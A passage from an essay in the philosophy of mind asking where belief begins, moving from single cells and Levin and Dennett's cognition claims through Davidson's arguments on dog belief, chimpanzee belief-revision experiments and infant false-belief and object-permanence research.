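Dexter and colleagues describe the cell as changing its mind. Their results do count against a single fixed response to beads, and against assuming that all cells of a species react alike. In one recording, the same pulse produced different behaviour in two cells. But Fodor's third sign was about creatures that react differently because they know different things, and a difference due to chance is not a difference in knowledge. A change of inner state also does not have to involve a representation. Campbell's example is a cheap chess computer that answers the same move differently on level 1 and level 2. We can explain the difference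 without saying that on level 2 the computer believes it should play better.

Learning might be better evidence. *Stentor coeruleus* habituates: it gradually stops responding to a harmless stimulus, such as repeated taps. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found signs that the cell habituates by chemically modifying its touch receptors and that it must make new proteins to forget. This fits an earlier model in which habituation switches off receptors at the cell's surface. If that model is right, the cell's memory of earlier taps is largely a loss of sensitivity to further taps.

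Associative learning, in which one stimulus comes to signal another, would be more impressive, but earlier claims to have found it in ciliates repeatedly failed to replicate. Refractor reports a 2026 study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which researchers gave *Stentor coeruleus* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeated the pair every 45 seconds, and concluded that the cells could learn the association. If this holds up, a weak tap can prepare a cell for a strong one that hasn't happened yet, which is closer to an expectation than habituation is.

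### Levin and Dennett on cells with agendas

Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin think biologists should be less nervous about describing cells in this way. In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), they observe that biologists readily say cells and their parts have functions, but don't think this commits them to purposes or understanding. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Do Cells Have Cognition?*, Levin and Dennett reply that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed mechanisms, "without mysticism", since the 1940s and 1950s.

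They also have a practical argument. Cells "decide" where to go, what signals to release and which other cells to stick to. As *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) summarises it, researchers who ignore these abilities and try to micromanage cells into working organs will fail. The argument resembles McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs to machines, but the need for such ascriptions is much greater with cells, since nobody fully understands how they build an organ.

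Their third argument is about scale. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they say that a single cell has limited memory and anticipation, and that its goals are roughly the size of the cell. When cells combine into tissues, brains and animals, the larger systems can represent and pursue bigger goals. On this view, evolution and development enlarge a capacity that cells already have. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, suggest measuring this capacity by how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to its problems.

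Levin and Dennett limit what they attribute to cells. They compare them to "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, notes that they don't claim such simple systems are conscious.

### Goals without beliefs

Someone can accept that cells pursue goals and still deny that they have beliefs. Goal-directed control requires a system to register how things are and correct for differences from a target, which even a thermostat does. A belief can also serve different desires. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge could lead her to the fridge if she wants one, keep her away if she is trying to drink less, or lead her to tell a thirsty guest where to look.

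When an enzyme that *E. coli* uses to navigate becomes less active, the change both registers that conditions are improving and keeps the cell swimming. We could translate that state equally well as "it's getting better" or "keep going", and we have no reason to split it into a belief and a desire.

The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* report that the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe the world and direct action "push-me pull-me" representations. One of her examples is a bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it away from oxygen. She takes the magnets' pull to represent the direction away from oxygen, rather than north, because avoiding oxygen is what helps the bacterium. A bar magnet held nearby could therefore mislead it. Unlike Fodor, Millikan allows that a bacterium can represent something, and even misrepresent it, but she lists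 six differences between such bacteria and people who use language. Her position shows how a cell's states could have content without being beliefs.

The separation between registering something and acting on it can increase gradually. *Stentor roeseli* has four responses to the same irritation, and a cell that learned to associate two taps would show slightly more separation. But neither has been shown to use the same information to serve different desires. This is a good reason to treat cells as clear cases of systems without beliefs, and so to accept that the series from a fertilised egg to an adult begins with a system that has none.

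## Dogs and chimpanzees

A dog's behaviour is much harder than a cell's to explain without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm made the point with a story that Davidson retells in "Rational Animals" (1982). A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see it turn, so he runs on to the oak, rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

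The story works partly because the dog is wrong. A paramecium swims away from light that is really there, but the dog can't be responding to a cat in the oak, because there isn't one. He seems to bark at the oak because he takes the cat to be in it.

### Which belief the dog has

The dog might believe that the cat is up an oak, up a tree, or up the thing he ran past this morning. These beliefs have different contents, even though all three descriptions fit the same object. Couto (2022) gives the example that someone can believe that Superman caught Lois Lane without believing that Clark Kent did. We can find out which of these a person believes by talking to them. But if a dog wags his tail when his owner, who happens to be the President, comes home, nothing he does seems to show whether he believes that his owner is home or that the President is.

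A natural reply is that the dog has a belief *about* the oak, however he thinks of it. Philosophers call this a *de re* ascription, which identifies what the belief is about but not how the believer thinks of it. A *de dicto* ascription specifies both. "He thinks the cat is up that tree" would then be true in the *de re* sense, with "that tree" being our phrase, not the dog's.

Davidson also argues against this. He holds that a belief gets its subject matter from its place in a network of other beliefs. Suppose a man says there is a squirrel in the kitchen, but he also thinks squirrels have scales, live in the sea and lay eggs. At some point we would stop taking his belief to be about squirrels. In Davidson's words, "too much mistake simply blurs the focus". He thinks having too few beliefs has the same effect. To believe anything about trees, a creature needs many other beliefs, such as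 that trees grow, need water and have leaves that burn. If the dog lacks most of these, we can't say his belief is about a tree, so the *de re* ascription fails as well.

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, put the general argument like this:

1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them.
2. We are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs to animals.
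3. So we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

They read Davidson as arguing that animals really have no beliefs. Couto thinks Davidson shows only that we could never confirm that they do, and she points out that he once called his case for a language requirement a proposal and not an argument. Davidson also claimed that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. If creatures without language have no beliefs, there may be a first believer in the evolutionary series, and step 2 of the argument from continuity may be false. If we merely can't tell whether they have beliefs, we can't conclude anything about where in the series believers begin.

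The network requirement also does little to set a boundary. Davidson gives no fixed list of beliefs that someone must have to think about trees. A botanist knows thousands of things about oaks, while someone who has always lived in a city may not know an oak from a maple, yet both can believe that the cat is up the oak. If a network can grow one belief at a time, "enough beliefs" is as vague as "tall".

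### Stich's dilemma

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, observes that some philosophers think animals obviously have beliefs and others think they obviously don't. He thinks both sides are wrong, and that more facts about animals wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is about whether our concept of belief properly applies to them.

Stich's dilemma arises because we want to say both that beliefs combine with desires to explain behaviour and that beliefs have contents. A dog's behaviour seems to have that kind of explanation, but we can't say what the contents of his beliefs are. If he is digging for a bone, "he believes there is a bone there" seems to credit him with a concept he lacks, since he has no idea that bones come from skeletons. We could replace "bone" with a list of the features he responds to, as the philosopher David Armstrong suggested. According to the blog Notes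 from the Wired's summary, Stich replies that this gives us a list of attributes we understand but still doesn't tell us what the dog believes. So either we allow beliefs whose contents we can't state, or we deny that dogs have any beliefs. Paraphrasing his young son, Stich answers, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

Davidson thinks a believer needs a large network of mostly true beliefs, whereas Stich thinks the person ascribing a belief has to share enough of the believer's network to translate it. Stich can therefore allow that a dog has beliefs in a much smaller network than ours, although he thinks we could never say what they are.

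That makes his version less threatening to realism about belief. How closely the dog's network resembles ours depends on us as well as on the dog. If the observers at the window knew much less about trees, their beliefs would be closer to the dog's, but the dog would still bark at the oak for the same reasons. Difficulty in translating a state into English is weak evidence that it has no content.

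### Simple thoughts and rough contents

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) defends a position between two extremes. *Lingualism* denies that animals without language have any thoughts. *Mentalism*, as he uses the word, holds that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. Glock thinks animals can have simple thoughts. In his view, Davidson's arguments help to show how simple these thoughts must be, but don't rule them out.

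The course notes *Donald Davidson* repeat a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. A dog can cower when his master picks up a stick, but it is hard to think of anything he could do today that would show an expectation about tomorrow in particular. Similarly, Malcolm's dog can show that he takes the cat to be up there, but not that he takes it to be up a tree planted in 1890.

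Glock admits that even the simple ascriptions fit awkwardly, because "believes", "cat" and "tree" have connections in our language that go beyond anything in the dog's life. But an awkward description can still be true, and we can often improve it by testing. Suppose the cat had run towards a telegraph pole. If the dog would have barked up the pole in the same way, "tree" is too specific, and "tall thing that cats climb" might be closer. If he goes back the next day to this oak and ignores the others, his belief is probably about this place rather than oaks in general. Each test rules out some contents but leaves more than one, much as the eye and the ear did for Dennett's thermostat.

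The remaining content is rough but far from empty. Whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oak, up the tree or just up there, he is mistaken, because the cat is in the maple. On each reading, we can also predict that he will leave if he hears the cat miaow behind him. Starzak and Newen similarly argue that we can ascribe approximate contents that are good enough to explain what an animal does. This seems a good answer to the second premise of the argument against animal belief, at least for animals whose behaviour gives us enough to test.

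One might still reply that ascribing beliefs to dogs is useful but not literally true. In *Animal Belief*, Fellows considers a dog, Fido, who rushes up to a piece of plastic shaped like a bone. He accepts that the best explanation may be that Fido believed there was a bone on the lawn, but denies that Fido literally believed it. Couto draws the same distinction and notes that it can also be useful to ascribe beliefs to heat-seeking missiles. To answer this reply, we need to know what a dog would have to be like for the ascription to be literally true.

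### One piece of information, many uses

Starzak and Newen start with cases in which talk of belief adds nothing. The smell of oleic acid triggers some ants to carry dead nestmates out of the nest, so once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do. By contrast, knowing that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge does not tell us what she will do.

On their account, a belief is a state that carries information and is *decoupled* from any particular reaction. An animal can combine it with other information and with different desires, and its behavior depends on the combination. They quote the philosopher Kim Sterelny's description of beliefs as "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none".

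Learning alone is not enough for belief. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches its nest, and flies off once it has led the predator away. It can learn that a particular person who has often come near without attacking is harmless, but it still has only one response to anything it classes as a predator in this situation. Starzak and Newen therefore class the plover's state, like that of Millikan's magnetic bacterium, as what she calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which describes the world and directs action at once.

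Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes jays that store both worms and peanuts. If they get hungry within a few hours, they go to the worms, which they prefer. Once the worms have had time to go bad, they go to the peanuts instead. If a rival watched them hide their food, they hide it again later. A jay therefore combines information about what it hid, where, how long ago and who was watching.

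On this account, Malcolm's dog hasn't yet shown that he has a belief. Starzak and Newen hold that no single piece of behaviour can settle the matter, and barking up the nearest tall object might be how this dog ends every chase. Better evidence would be his using the cat's supposed position in several ways. If he goes round by the gate when a fence blocks his way to the oak, he is using that information to plan a new route. If the cat has scratched him and he now keeps away from the oak, the same information is serving a different desire. If he slips indoors to eat the cat's dinner while he takes the cat to be up the tree, the information is serving a third. Anyone who has lived with a dog will expect him to pass some tests like these. Ruhr University Bochum lists border collies, along with rats and chimpanzees, among the animals that have shown this kind of flexible behaviour.

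Because a state can combine with few or many others, Starzak and Newen conclude that states can be more or less belief-like. This also lets them answer the first premise of the argument against animal belief. A broad pattern of flexible behaviour can show that an animal has belief-like states even if we can't say exactly what it believes on a given occasion.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a similar view of belief but treats decoupling as all or nothing. He thinks some animals are more flexible than others because they differ in working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. If he is right, some animal in the evolutionary series may have been the first with a fully decoupled state, and step 2 of the argument from continuity would be in doubt. Starzak and Newen think decoupling more plausibly evolved gradually. They don't prove it, but it is easy to imagine.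 A state that leads only to fleeing could come to affect where an animal feeds, and later where it nests, and none of these additions looks like the point where belief began.

### Two boxes and a piece of food

Much better evidence comes from chimpanzees. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds when they should. They ran five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

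In the basic set-up, an experimenter hides food in one of two boxes and gives the chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them. The chimpanzee chooses a box. The experimenter then gives a clue pointing to the other box, and the chimpanzee chooses again. Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that the animals ranked seeing the food above hearing it rattle in a shaken box, and hearing it above finding traces such as crumbs. A rattle could therefore be the stronger or the weaker clue, depending on the other clue.

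The first two experiments compared the two orders. Chimpanzees were more likely to switch boxes when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did. A 2026 conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, gives the figures for 15 animals: χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other, with *p* < .001 in both. (χ² measures how far the results depart from what we would expect if the order made no difference. A *p* below .001 means that chance alone would produce a departure that large less than once in a thousand times.)

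The third experiment added a box with no clue, and the experimenter then took away the box with the strong clue. Most of the chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none, so they had evidently kept track of the second-best option.

The fourth experiment tested how chimpanzees respond to redundant evidence. Sometimes the experimenter shook the same box twice, so the chimpanzee heard the same piece of food again. At other times the chimpanzee heard a second piece drop into the box. Chimpanzees were significantly more likely to change their choice after hearing the second piece than after hearing the first one again.

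In the fifth experiment, the experimenter undermined a clue that the chimpanzee had relied on. A chimpanzee that had chosen a box because it rattled saw the experimenter take out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. A chimpanzee that had chosen a box because it saw food through blurry glass was then shown either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen (22 animals, χ² = 16.27, *p* again below .001). The effect showed no sign of differing between sounds and sights (χ² = 0.11, *p* = .743).

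The abstract and the *Science* paper number the experiments differently. The abstract omits the paper's third and fourth experiments, so its third is the one with the stone and the picture, and its fourth is a later one about competitors. In that later experiment, 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzees could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see what the evidence was. They changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though this result was much less decisive (*z* = 2.02, *p* = .043).

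These are differences between averages, so not every chimpanzee chose rationally every time. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (*The evolution of rationality*, 2025) that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and that about 18 in 20 of them showed the expected pattern.

### What rational revision predicts

A worked example with invented numbers shows why the order of the clues matters. Suppose a rattle is three times as likely from a box with the food in it as from one without, and a glimpse of food is twelve times as likely. Before any clue, the odds are 1 to 1. Each clue then multiplies the odds in favour of its box by its ratio, 3 for a rattle and 12 for a glimpse.

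- **Weak clue first.** The left box rattles, so the odds are 3 to 1 for the left, and the chimpanzee should choose it. Then it glimpses food in the right box. The odds become 3 to 12, which is 4 to 1 for the right, and it should switch.
- **Strong clue first.** The chimpanzee glimpses food in the right box, so the odds are 12 to 1 for the right. Then the left box rattles. The odds fall to 12 to 3, which is still 4 to 1 for the right, and it should stay.

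The final odds are the same in both cases because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A rational chimpanzee therefore ends up choosing the right-hand box either way, and changes its choice only when the weak clue came first.

The same arithmetic applies to redundant evidence. Suppose the left box has rattled, which is worth 3, and the right box has a clue worth 5, so the chimpanzee prefers the right. Shaking the left box again adds nothing, because whatever rattled the first time is bound to rattle again, so the odds stay at 5 to 3 in favor of the right. A new, independent clue for the left box, also worth 3, would change the odds to 5 to 9, and the chimpanzee should switch.

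Suppose the left box rattles, which is evidence worth 3, and a trail of peanuts, worth 2, leads to the right box. The odds are then 3 to 2 that the food is on the left. If the experimenter takes a stone out of the left box, the rattle is no longer evidence of food, because the stone would have made the noise anyway. The rattle's value falls from 3 to 1, and the odds become 2 to 1 for the right box. If the experimenter takes out a leaf instead, the odds stay at 3 to 2 for the left, because a leaf can't rattle.

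### Simpler explanations

A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both orders, and one that always stuck with its first choice would never switch. The first two experiments rule out both habits as explanations of the overall pattern.

The experiments don't rule out a slightly more complex rule. Perhaps each clue makes a box more attractive, and the chimpanzee goes to the most attractive box. Seeing food would add the most attraction, then hearing it, then crumbs. This rule also predicts the third result, since the chimpanzee would choose a weakly attractive box over one with no attraction. Engelmann told Krywko that many other animals would probably pass the first two tests. He calls the ability those tests reveal a rudimentary form of rationality.

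The fourth experiment was meant to go further, by testing whether chimpanzees recognise redundant evidence. If each clue just added to a box's attraction, a second rattle should have added as much as a new clue. But animals get used to repeated sounds, as even *Stentor* gets used to repeated taps, so the second rattle may have had less effect for that reason alone. A chimpanzee that hears a second piece of food drop into a box might also choose that box in the hope of a bigger meal. Neither explanation requires the chimpanzee to recognise that evidence is redundant.

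The fifth experiment is the hardest to explain away. The chimpanzees weren't just reacting to the sight of an object coming out of the box, because a leaf came out in the comparison trials. They might have learned that stones mean no food, but that wouldn't explain why they also switched after seeing the picture.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent evidence and weigh it in a reflective process. The study's design does not clearly exclude a more modest reading, in which the chimpanzee revises its view of what is in the box without thinking about its evidence at all. It may first take there to be something hard in the box, probably food, and then see a stone come out and conclude that the hard thing was the stone. The picture allows the same reading, because what looked like an apple turns out to be part of the screen.

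The modest reading still supports nearly as strong a case that the chimpanzee has beliefs. On either reading, the chimpanzee takes the food to be somewhere it can't see and changes its mind for a good reason. The readings differ only on whether it also thinks about its reasons, and many human beliefs change without that kind of reflection.

The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey raise a further worry, that an animal in tests like these may consider only one piece of evidence at a time. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when apes received new evidence that conflicted with the old and was equally strong, they looked for more information, and they first checked where they had previously taken the food to be. An ape thinking only of the new evidence would have had no reason to start there. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)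 recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees pick one of two cups and then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, as if they knew they were guessing.

By Starzak and Newen's standard, chimpanzees combine pieces of information very well. We learn less about different desires from the box experiments, because the animals wanted food throughout. Jones and Call come a little closer to testing the role of desires, because their chimpanzees used what they knew about a cup to decide whether to gamble on it. But we still don't know exactly what a chimpanzee believes about a box. Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher who was not involved in the 2025 study, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he was agnostic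 about the content of their reflections, and they may think mainly in pictures. This is Stich's problem again, but it looks much less serious given the evidence that the animals revise their beliefs, whatever those are.

### Darwin's claim and "Darwin's mistake"

Darwin said in *The Descent of Man* that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) disagree in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that human bodies and brains evolved gradually from those of other animals, but they see a deep discontinuity between human minds and all others.

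Penn and colleagues locate the difference between human and animal minds in reasoning about relations. In one kind of test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and then has to choose between a different pair of identical shapes, which is correct, and a pair that don't match. A person notices that the first pair and the correct choice both show sameness. Some animals pass, but Penn and colleagues argue that they could do so by comparing how varied each display looks. On their view, other animals can learn a great deal about relations they perceive, but only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of more abstract ones, as we do in analogies and in explanations that mention hidden causes.

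The stone experiment narrows the gap that Penn and colleagues describe but doesn't close it. The stone matters only because of its relation to an earlier rattle, whose cause was hidden at the time. But Penn and colleagues could adopt the modest reading, on which the chimpanzee keeps track of an object in a box and needs no abstract idea of evidence.

Even if Penn and colleagues are right about the gap between human and animal minds, they have not shown where belief begins. A dog that can't see what two pairs of shapes have in common may still believe the cat is up the oak. A gap between living species also wouldn't show that any mother differed sharply from her daughter, since the intermediate forms are extinct. Penn and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in how closely human and other minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols. That is a matter of degree, even if the difference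 is very large and gives people abilities that other animals lack entirely. They clearly disagree with Darwin about how much of human thought has precursors in other animals, but it is less clear that they disagree with him about whether there was a first creature with a human mind.

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) compares animal minds with human belief more directly. It holds that an animal has beliefs only if some of its representations have a language-like structure and it forms, stores and updates them in roughly the way people do. These representationalist conditions are demanding, but the paper concludes that a vast number of species are likely to have beliefs, citing signs of logical inference in parrots and chimpanzees and tentative evidence of abstract representation in bees. It also concludes that the lower bound is fuzzy, because an animal can have some of the features that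 make up each condition without the others. It might draw some logical inferences and not others, or store information as we do but update it differently. Such an animal could remain a borderline case even if biologists knew everything about how its mind worked.

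## Infants before and during language learning

The stages of child development are easier to study than those of evolution, because psychologists can test the same child at five months, one year and four years. They are also awkward for Davidson's view that belief requires language, since every adult with beliefs was once an infant without language.

Davidson admitted that he couldn't describe the change. The lecture slides *Davidson's Challenge* quote his 1999 paper "The Emergence of Thought", in which he says that we have many vocabularies for mindless nature and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". Anyone who tries to describe what is going on in the head of a child with only a few words will therefore fail. *From Thought to Language to Thought* (Rakoczy, 2010) quotes him as adding that he was thankful not to be in developmental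 psychology.

### Missing words or missing facts

Infants may pass through stages between mindlessness and thought that we describe badly because we lack the words. If there are no such stages, each child begins to have beliefs at a particular moment.

Davidson speaks of intermediate steps, which suggests that the steps exist and we lack only the words to describe them. But Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, quotes a stronger claim from the same Davidson paper, that "there cannot be a sequence of emerging features of the mental", at least if we describe those features in the usual terms for minds. Davidson says we could describe every step in the terms of physics, but that wouldn't explain how thought arose.

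He held this because he thought the terms for minds apply all together or not at all. On his view, a creature can't have one belief without many others (the network requirement that counted against Malcolm's dog), and it can't have any beliefs without the concept of belief. If so, an infant couldn't acquire the ingredients one at a time. So whether the gap is only in our words depends largely on whether a creature can have some of the ingredients without the others.

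*Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne, 2018) begins with Davidson's 1991 remark that people can use words as they please, but that anyone who wants to talk about thought before language has to explain precisely what they mean.

### From being wrong to having language

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument roughly as follows:

1. Anything that has desires, hopes or other attitudes of this kind has beliefs.
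2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything without language has no beliefs, desires or hopes.

Pérez (2005) explains in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?* that, for Davidson, having a belief means being prepared to change it in light of new information. Davidson thinks that to do this, a believer has to distinguish what it merely believes from what is true.

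Davidson's example, which Notes from the Wired retells, is a coin in a pocket. If you believe you have a coin there and find the pocket empty, you are surprised, but you wouldn't be if you had no opinion about the pocket. Davidson thinks surprise requires you to go from believing that there is a coin to believing that there isn't, and also to notice that your earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

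Language comes in at the third step. To grasp that you could be wrong, you need the idea of how things are regardless of what anyone thinks. Davidson held that we get this idea by comparing our reactions to something with another person's. If two people look at a distant animal and one says "cow" while the other says "horse", each has a reason to distinguish what someone takes the animal to be from what it is. He called this arrangement of two people and an object *triangulation*. Pérez considers the third step the weakest, and reports that Davidson admitted he couldn't prove that talking to another person is the only way to get the idea.

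### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies objects that the argument works only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through.

In the most demanding sense, a child has the concept of belief if she understands that other people can have false beliefs and when they are likely to have them. Most psychologists think this understanding develops at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and nobody seriously doubts that they have beliefs, so step 2 is false on this reading.

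In the least demanding sense, having the concept only means understanding that things can be different from how one thinks they are. Step 2 is then more plausible, but Roskies argues that step 3 is false, because infants show surprise long before they talk. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, infants as young as five months saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Davidson might reply that infants already have an immature capacity for language. But monkeys, which never learn to talk, also look longer when something violates their expectations.

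Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, in which having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to others. She concedes that the evidence about creatures without language is weakest for this sense, but Davidson gives no reason why a believer would need this ability.

So no single sense of the concept makes both step 2 and step 3 plausible, because step 2 needs an undemanding sense and step 3 a demanding one.

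Wynn's experiment is weaker support than Roskies suggests for the claim that infants grasp the difference between belief and reality. An infant could compare a stored image of two toys with the one toy in front of her, register the mismatch and keep looking, without thinking about the stored image at all. Roskies says that an infant who trusts her eyes over the image may count as grasping the difference, which seems generous, because *E. coli* also compares a stored value with a current one and does not grasp it.

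But this doesn't help Davidson much. If infants can correct their expectations without thinking about them, then it is possible to be wrong without grasping that one was wrong. Malcolm's dog was wrong about the cat whether or not he ever realised it. Davidson would then need a reason to deny that the infant's expectation is a belief, and her lack of the concept of belief wouldn't be enough.

Pérez adds evidence that children acquire mental concepts at different times. Two-year-olds usually understand wanting, and young children explain what people do by saying things like "He wanted a candy", but they don't understand false belief until about four. Davidson could say that the two-year-old's concept of desire is different from the four-year-old's. Pérez calls this *ad hoc*, though a concept might well change as a child learns related ones. Even so, the two-year-old uses some concept to explain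 what people do, and Davidson has no term for it.

### Tests of false belief

In the standard test, a child watches a boy put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Someone then moves the chocolate to another cupboard, and an experimenter asks the child where the boy will look for it when he comes back. Three-year-olds usually choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now, but from about four, most children choose the one where he left it.

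The standard false-belief test requires a child to follow a story and answer a question, so younger children might fail it for reasons unrelated to belief. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tried a version without words. Infants of 15 months watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some trials, the toy then moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. In those trials, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief.

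Researchers soon reported similar results with other methods. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a contribution to the later dispute, divides the methods into three main kinds. Some measure how long infants look at an unexpected event, others examine how infants interact with a person who has a false belief, and others track where infants look when they anticipate what someone will do.

Several attempts to repeat the findings have failed:

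- Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) measured looking times in 18-month-olds and found no sign of a clear prediction about someone with a false belief. They suggest that infants of this age may track whether a person knows something, without consistently representing what the person wrongly believes.
- *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports tests of 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, using the original films, with two of the original researchers taking part. Only about half the children looked to where the person was about to act, even when nobody had a false belief. Since the films didn't reliably make children anticipate anything, they couldn't reveal whether the children understood false beliefs.

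A larger group of laboratories designed a study of about 520 toddlers and 408 adults to answer the more basic question of whether people's anticipatory looks differ depending on whether the person they are watching knows where a thing is. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) also mention some positive evidence of early understanding, from a newer looking task with several trials per child.

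The evidence on apes has a similar history. Rakoczy describes experiments in which chimpanzees competing for food took account of what a rival had and hadn't seen. For years, researchers found that apes could distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but had no good evidence that they understood false belief. Then in 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films of a person looking for something that had moved without his knowledge, and reported that the apes looked in anticipation towards where he wrongly believed it was. This kind of measure later failed with two-year-olds, so the ape result needs the same caution.

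These experiments test whether a child or an ape has the *concept* of belief. That matters to whether it has beliefs only if Davidson's second step is right and having beliefs requires having the concept. Neither outcome of the replication dispute would save his argument. If 15-month-olds understand false belief, they have the concept with hardly any language. If children don't understand it until four, they spend about two years telling us what they believe without having the concept.

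### What language adds

Rakoczy thinks Davidson is partly right about language. Children who know more language do better on false-belief tests, but that alone could have many explanations. Training studies are more convincing, because practice with sentences about what people think significantly improves children's performance. Deaf children who grow up with sign language pass the tests at the usual age, while deaf children taught only to speak, whose language develops late, can be years behind. So people may well need language to acquire the concept of belief. But Rakoczy sees no reason to accept Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires having that concept.

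He holds that some thinking comes before language, helps a child learn to talk, and then changes as she learns. He objects both to philosophers who deny all thought before language and to those, such as Fodor, who treat language as a way of expressing thoughts we could have had without it.

At around one year, infants start to follow other people's gaze and point things out to them. Early in their second year, they copy people selectively. If they see a woman switch on a light with her head because her hands are busy, they use their hands to switch it on. If her hands are free, they copy the head movement, apparently because they take the odd method to be part of what she meant to do.

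Young children also understand some things before they can put them into words. When an experimenter pretends to spill tea, two-year-olds pretend to wipe the table. When he seems to be trying to pour from a closed container and failing, they open it and really pour. They respond differently to pretending and trying, but they can't reliably say which he was doing until some years later. A parent who relied only on a two-year-old's answers would therefore miss the distinction she shows in her behavior.

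### The hidden toy

A similar mismatch appears much earlier, with objects that are out of sight. *Object permanence* is the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who first studied it in infants, tested it by hiding things and watching whether the infants searched for them.

Wynn's five-month-olds seemed to expect two toys behind the screen. But if someone covers a toy with a cloth, an infant of that age usually doesn't try to get it, even if she was about to grab it. According to Rakoczy, infants start searching at around eight months.

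Even then, infants make a mistake that psychologists call the *A-not-B error*. An experimenter hides a toy several times in one place, A, and the infant finds it each time. He then hides it in a second place, B, while she watches. After a short delay, she searches at A. Infants usually stop making this error when they are around a year old.

By 18 months, infants can manage a harder search task. The experimenter hides a toy in a small container, moves the container in and out of two bigger ones, and lets the infant search. The infant checks each container in turn, as if reasoning that if the toy isn't in one, it must be in another. Rakoczy reports that cats, dogs and monkeys reach the eight-month stage and great apes reach the 18-month stage.

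Something in a five-month-old seems to register that a toy is under a cloth, but she doesn't use this information to get what she wants. She doesn't fit a natural picture of the mind described in *Davidson's Challenge*, on which a person either knows that there is a spider behind the book and can act for that reason, or doesn't know and can't. That picture leads us to expect a plain answer to whether the infant believes that the toy is under the cloth.

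We could save the natural picture by saying that she believes the toy is there but hasn't learned how to remove a cover. Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested this in 1997. They taught seven-month-olds to bring a distant toy within reach, for example by pulling the towel it stood on. The infants did this much less when the toy was behind an opaque screen than when it was behind a transparent one. Since they could retrieve the toys they saw, a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation.

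### One trace, several thresholds

Munakata and colleagues proposed that an infant's representation of a hidden object can vary in strength. While she can see the object, the sight of it keeps the representation strong. Once it disappears, connections between her brain cells have to keep the representation active, and these connections strengthen with experience. Looking longer at something unexpected requires only a weak representation, while reaching for something hidden requires a stronger one. The researchers built simple neural networks that learned in this way, and the networks succeeded at "looking" before they succeeded at "reaching".

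For example, suppose that looking longer requires a trace of strength 2 and lifting a cloth requires 6 (these numbers are invented). At five months, a hidden toy leaves a trace of 3, so the infant looks longer if the toy seems to vanish but doesn't search for it. At nine months, the toy leaves a trace of 7, so she searches.

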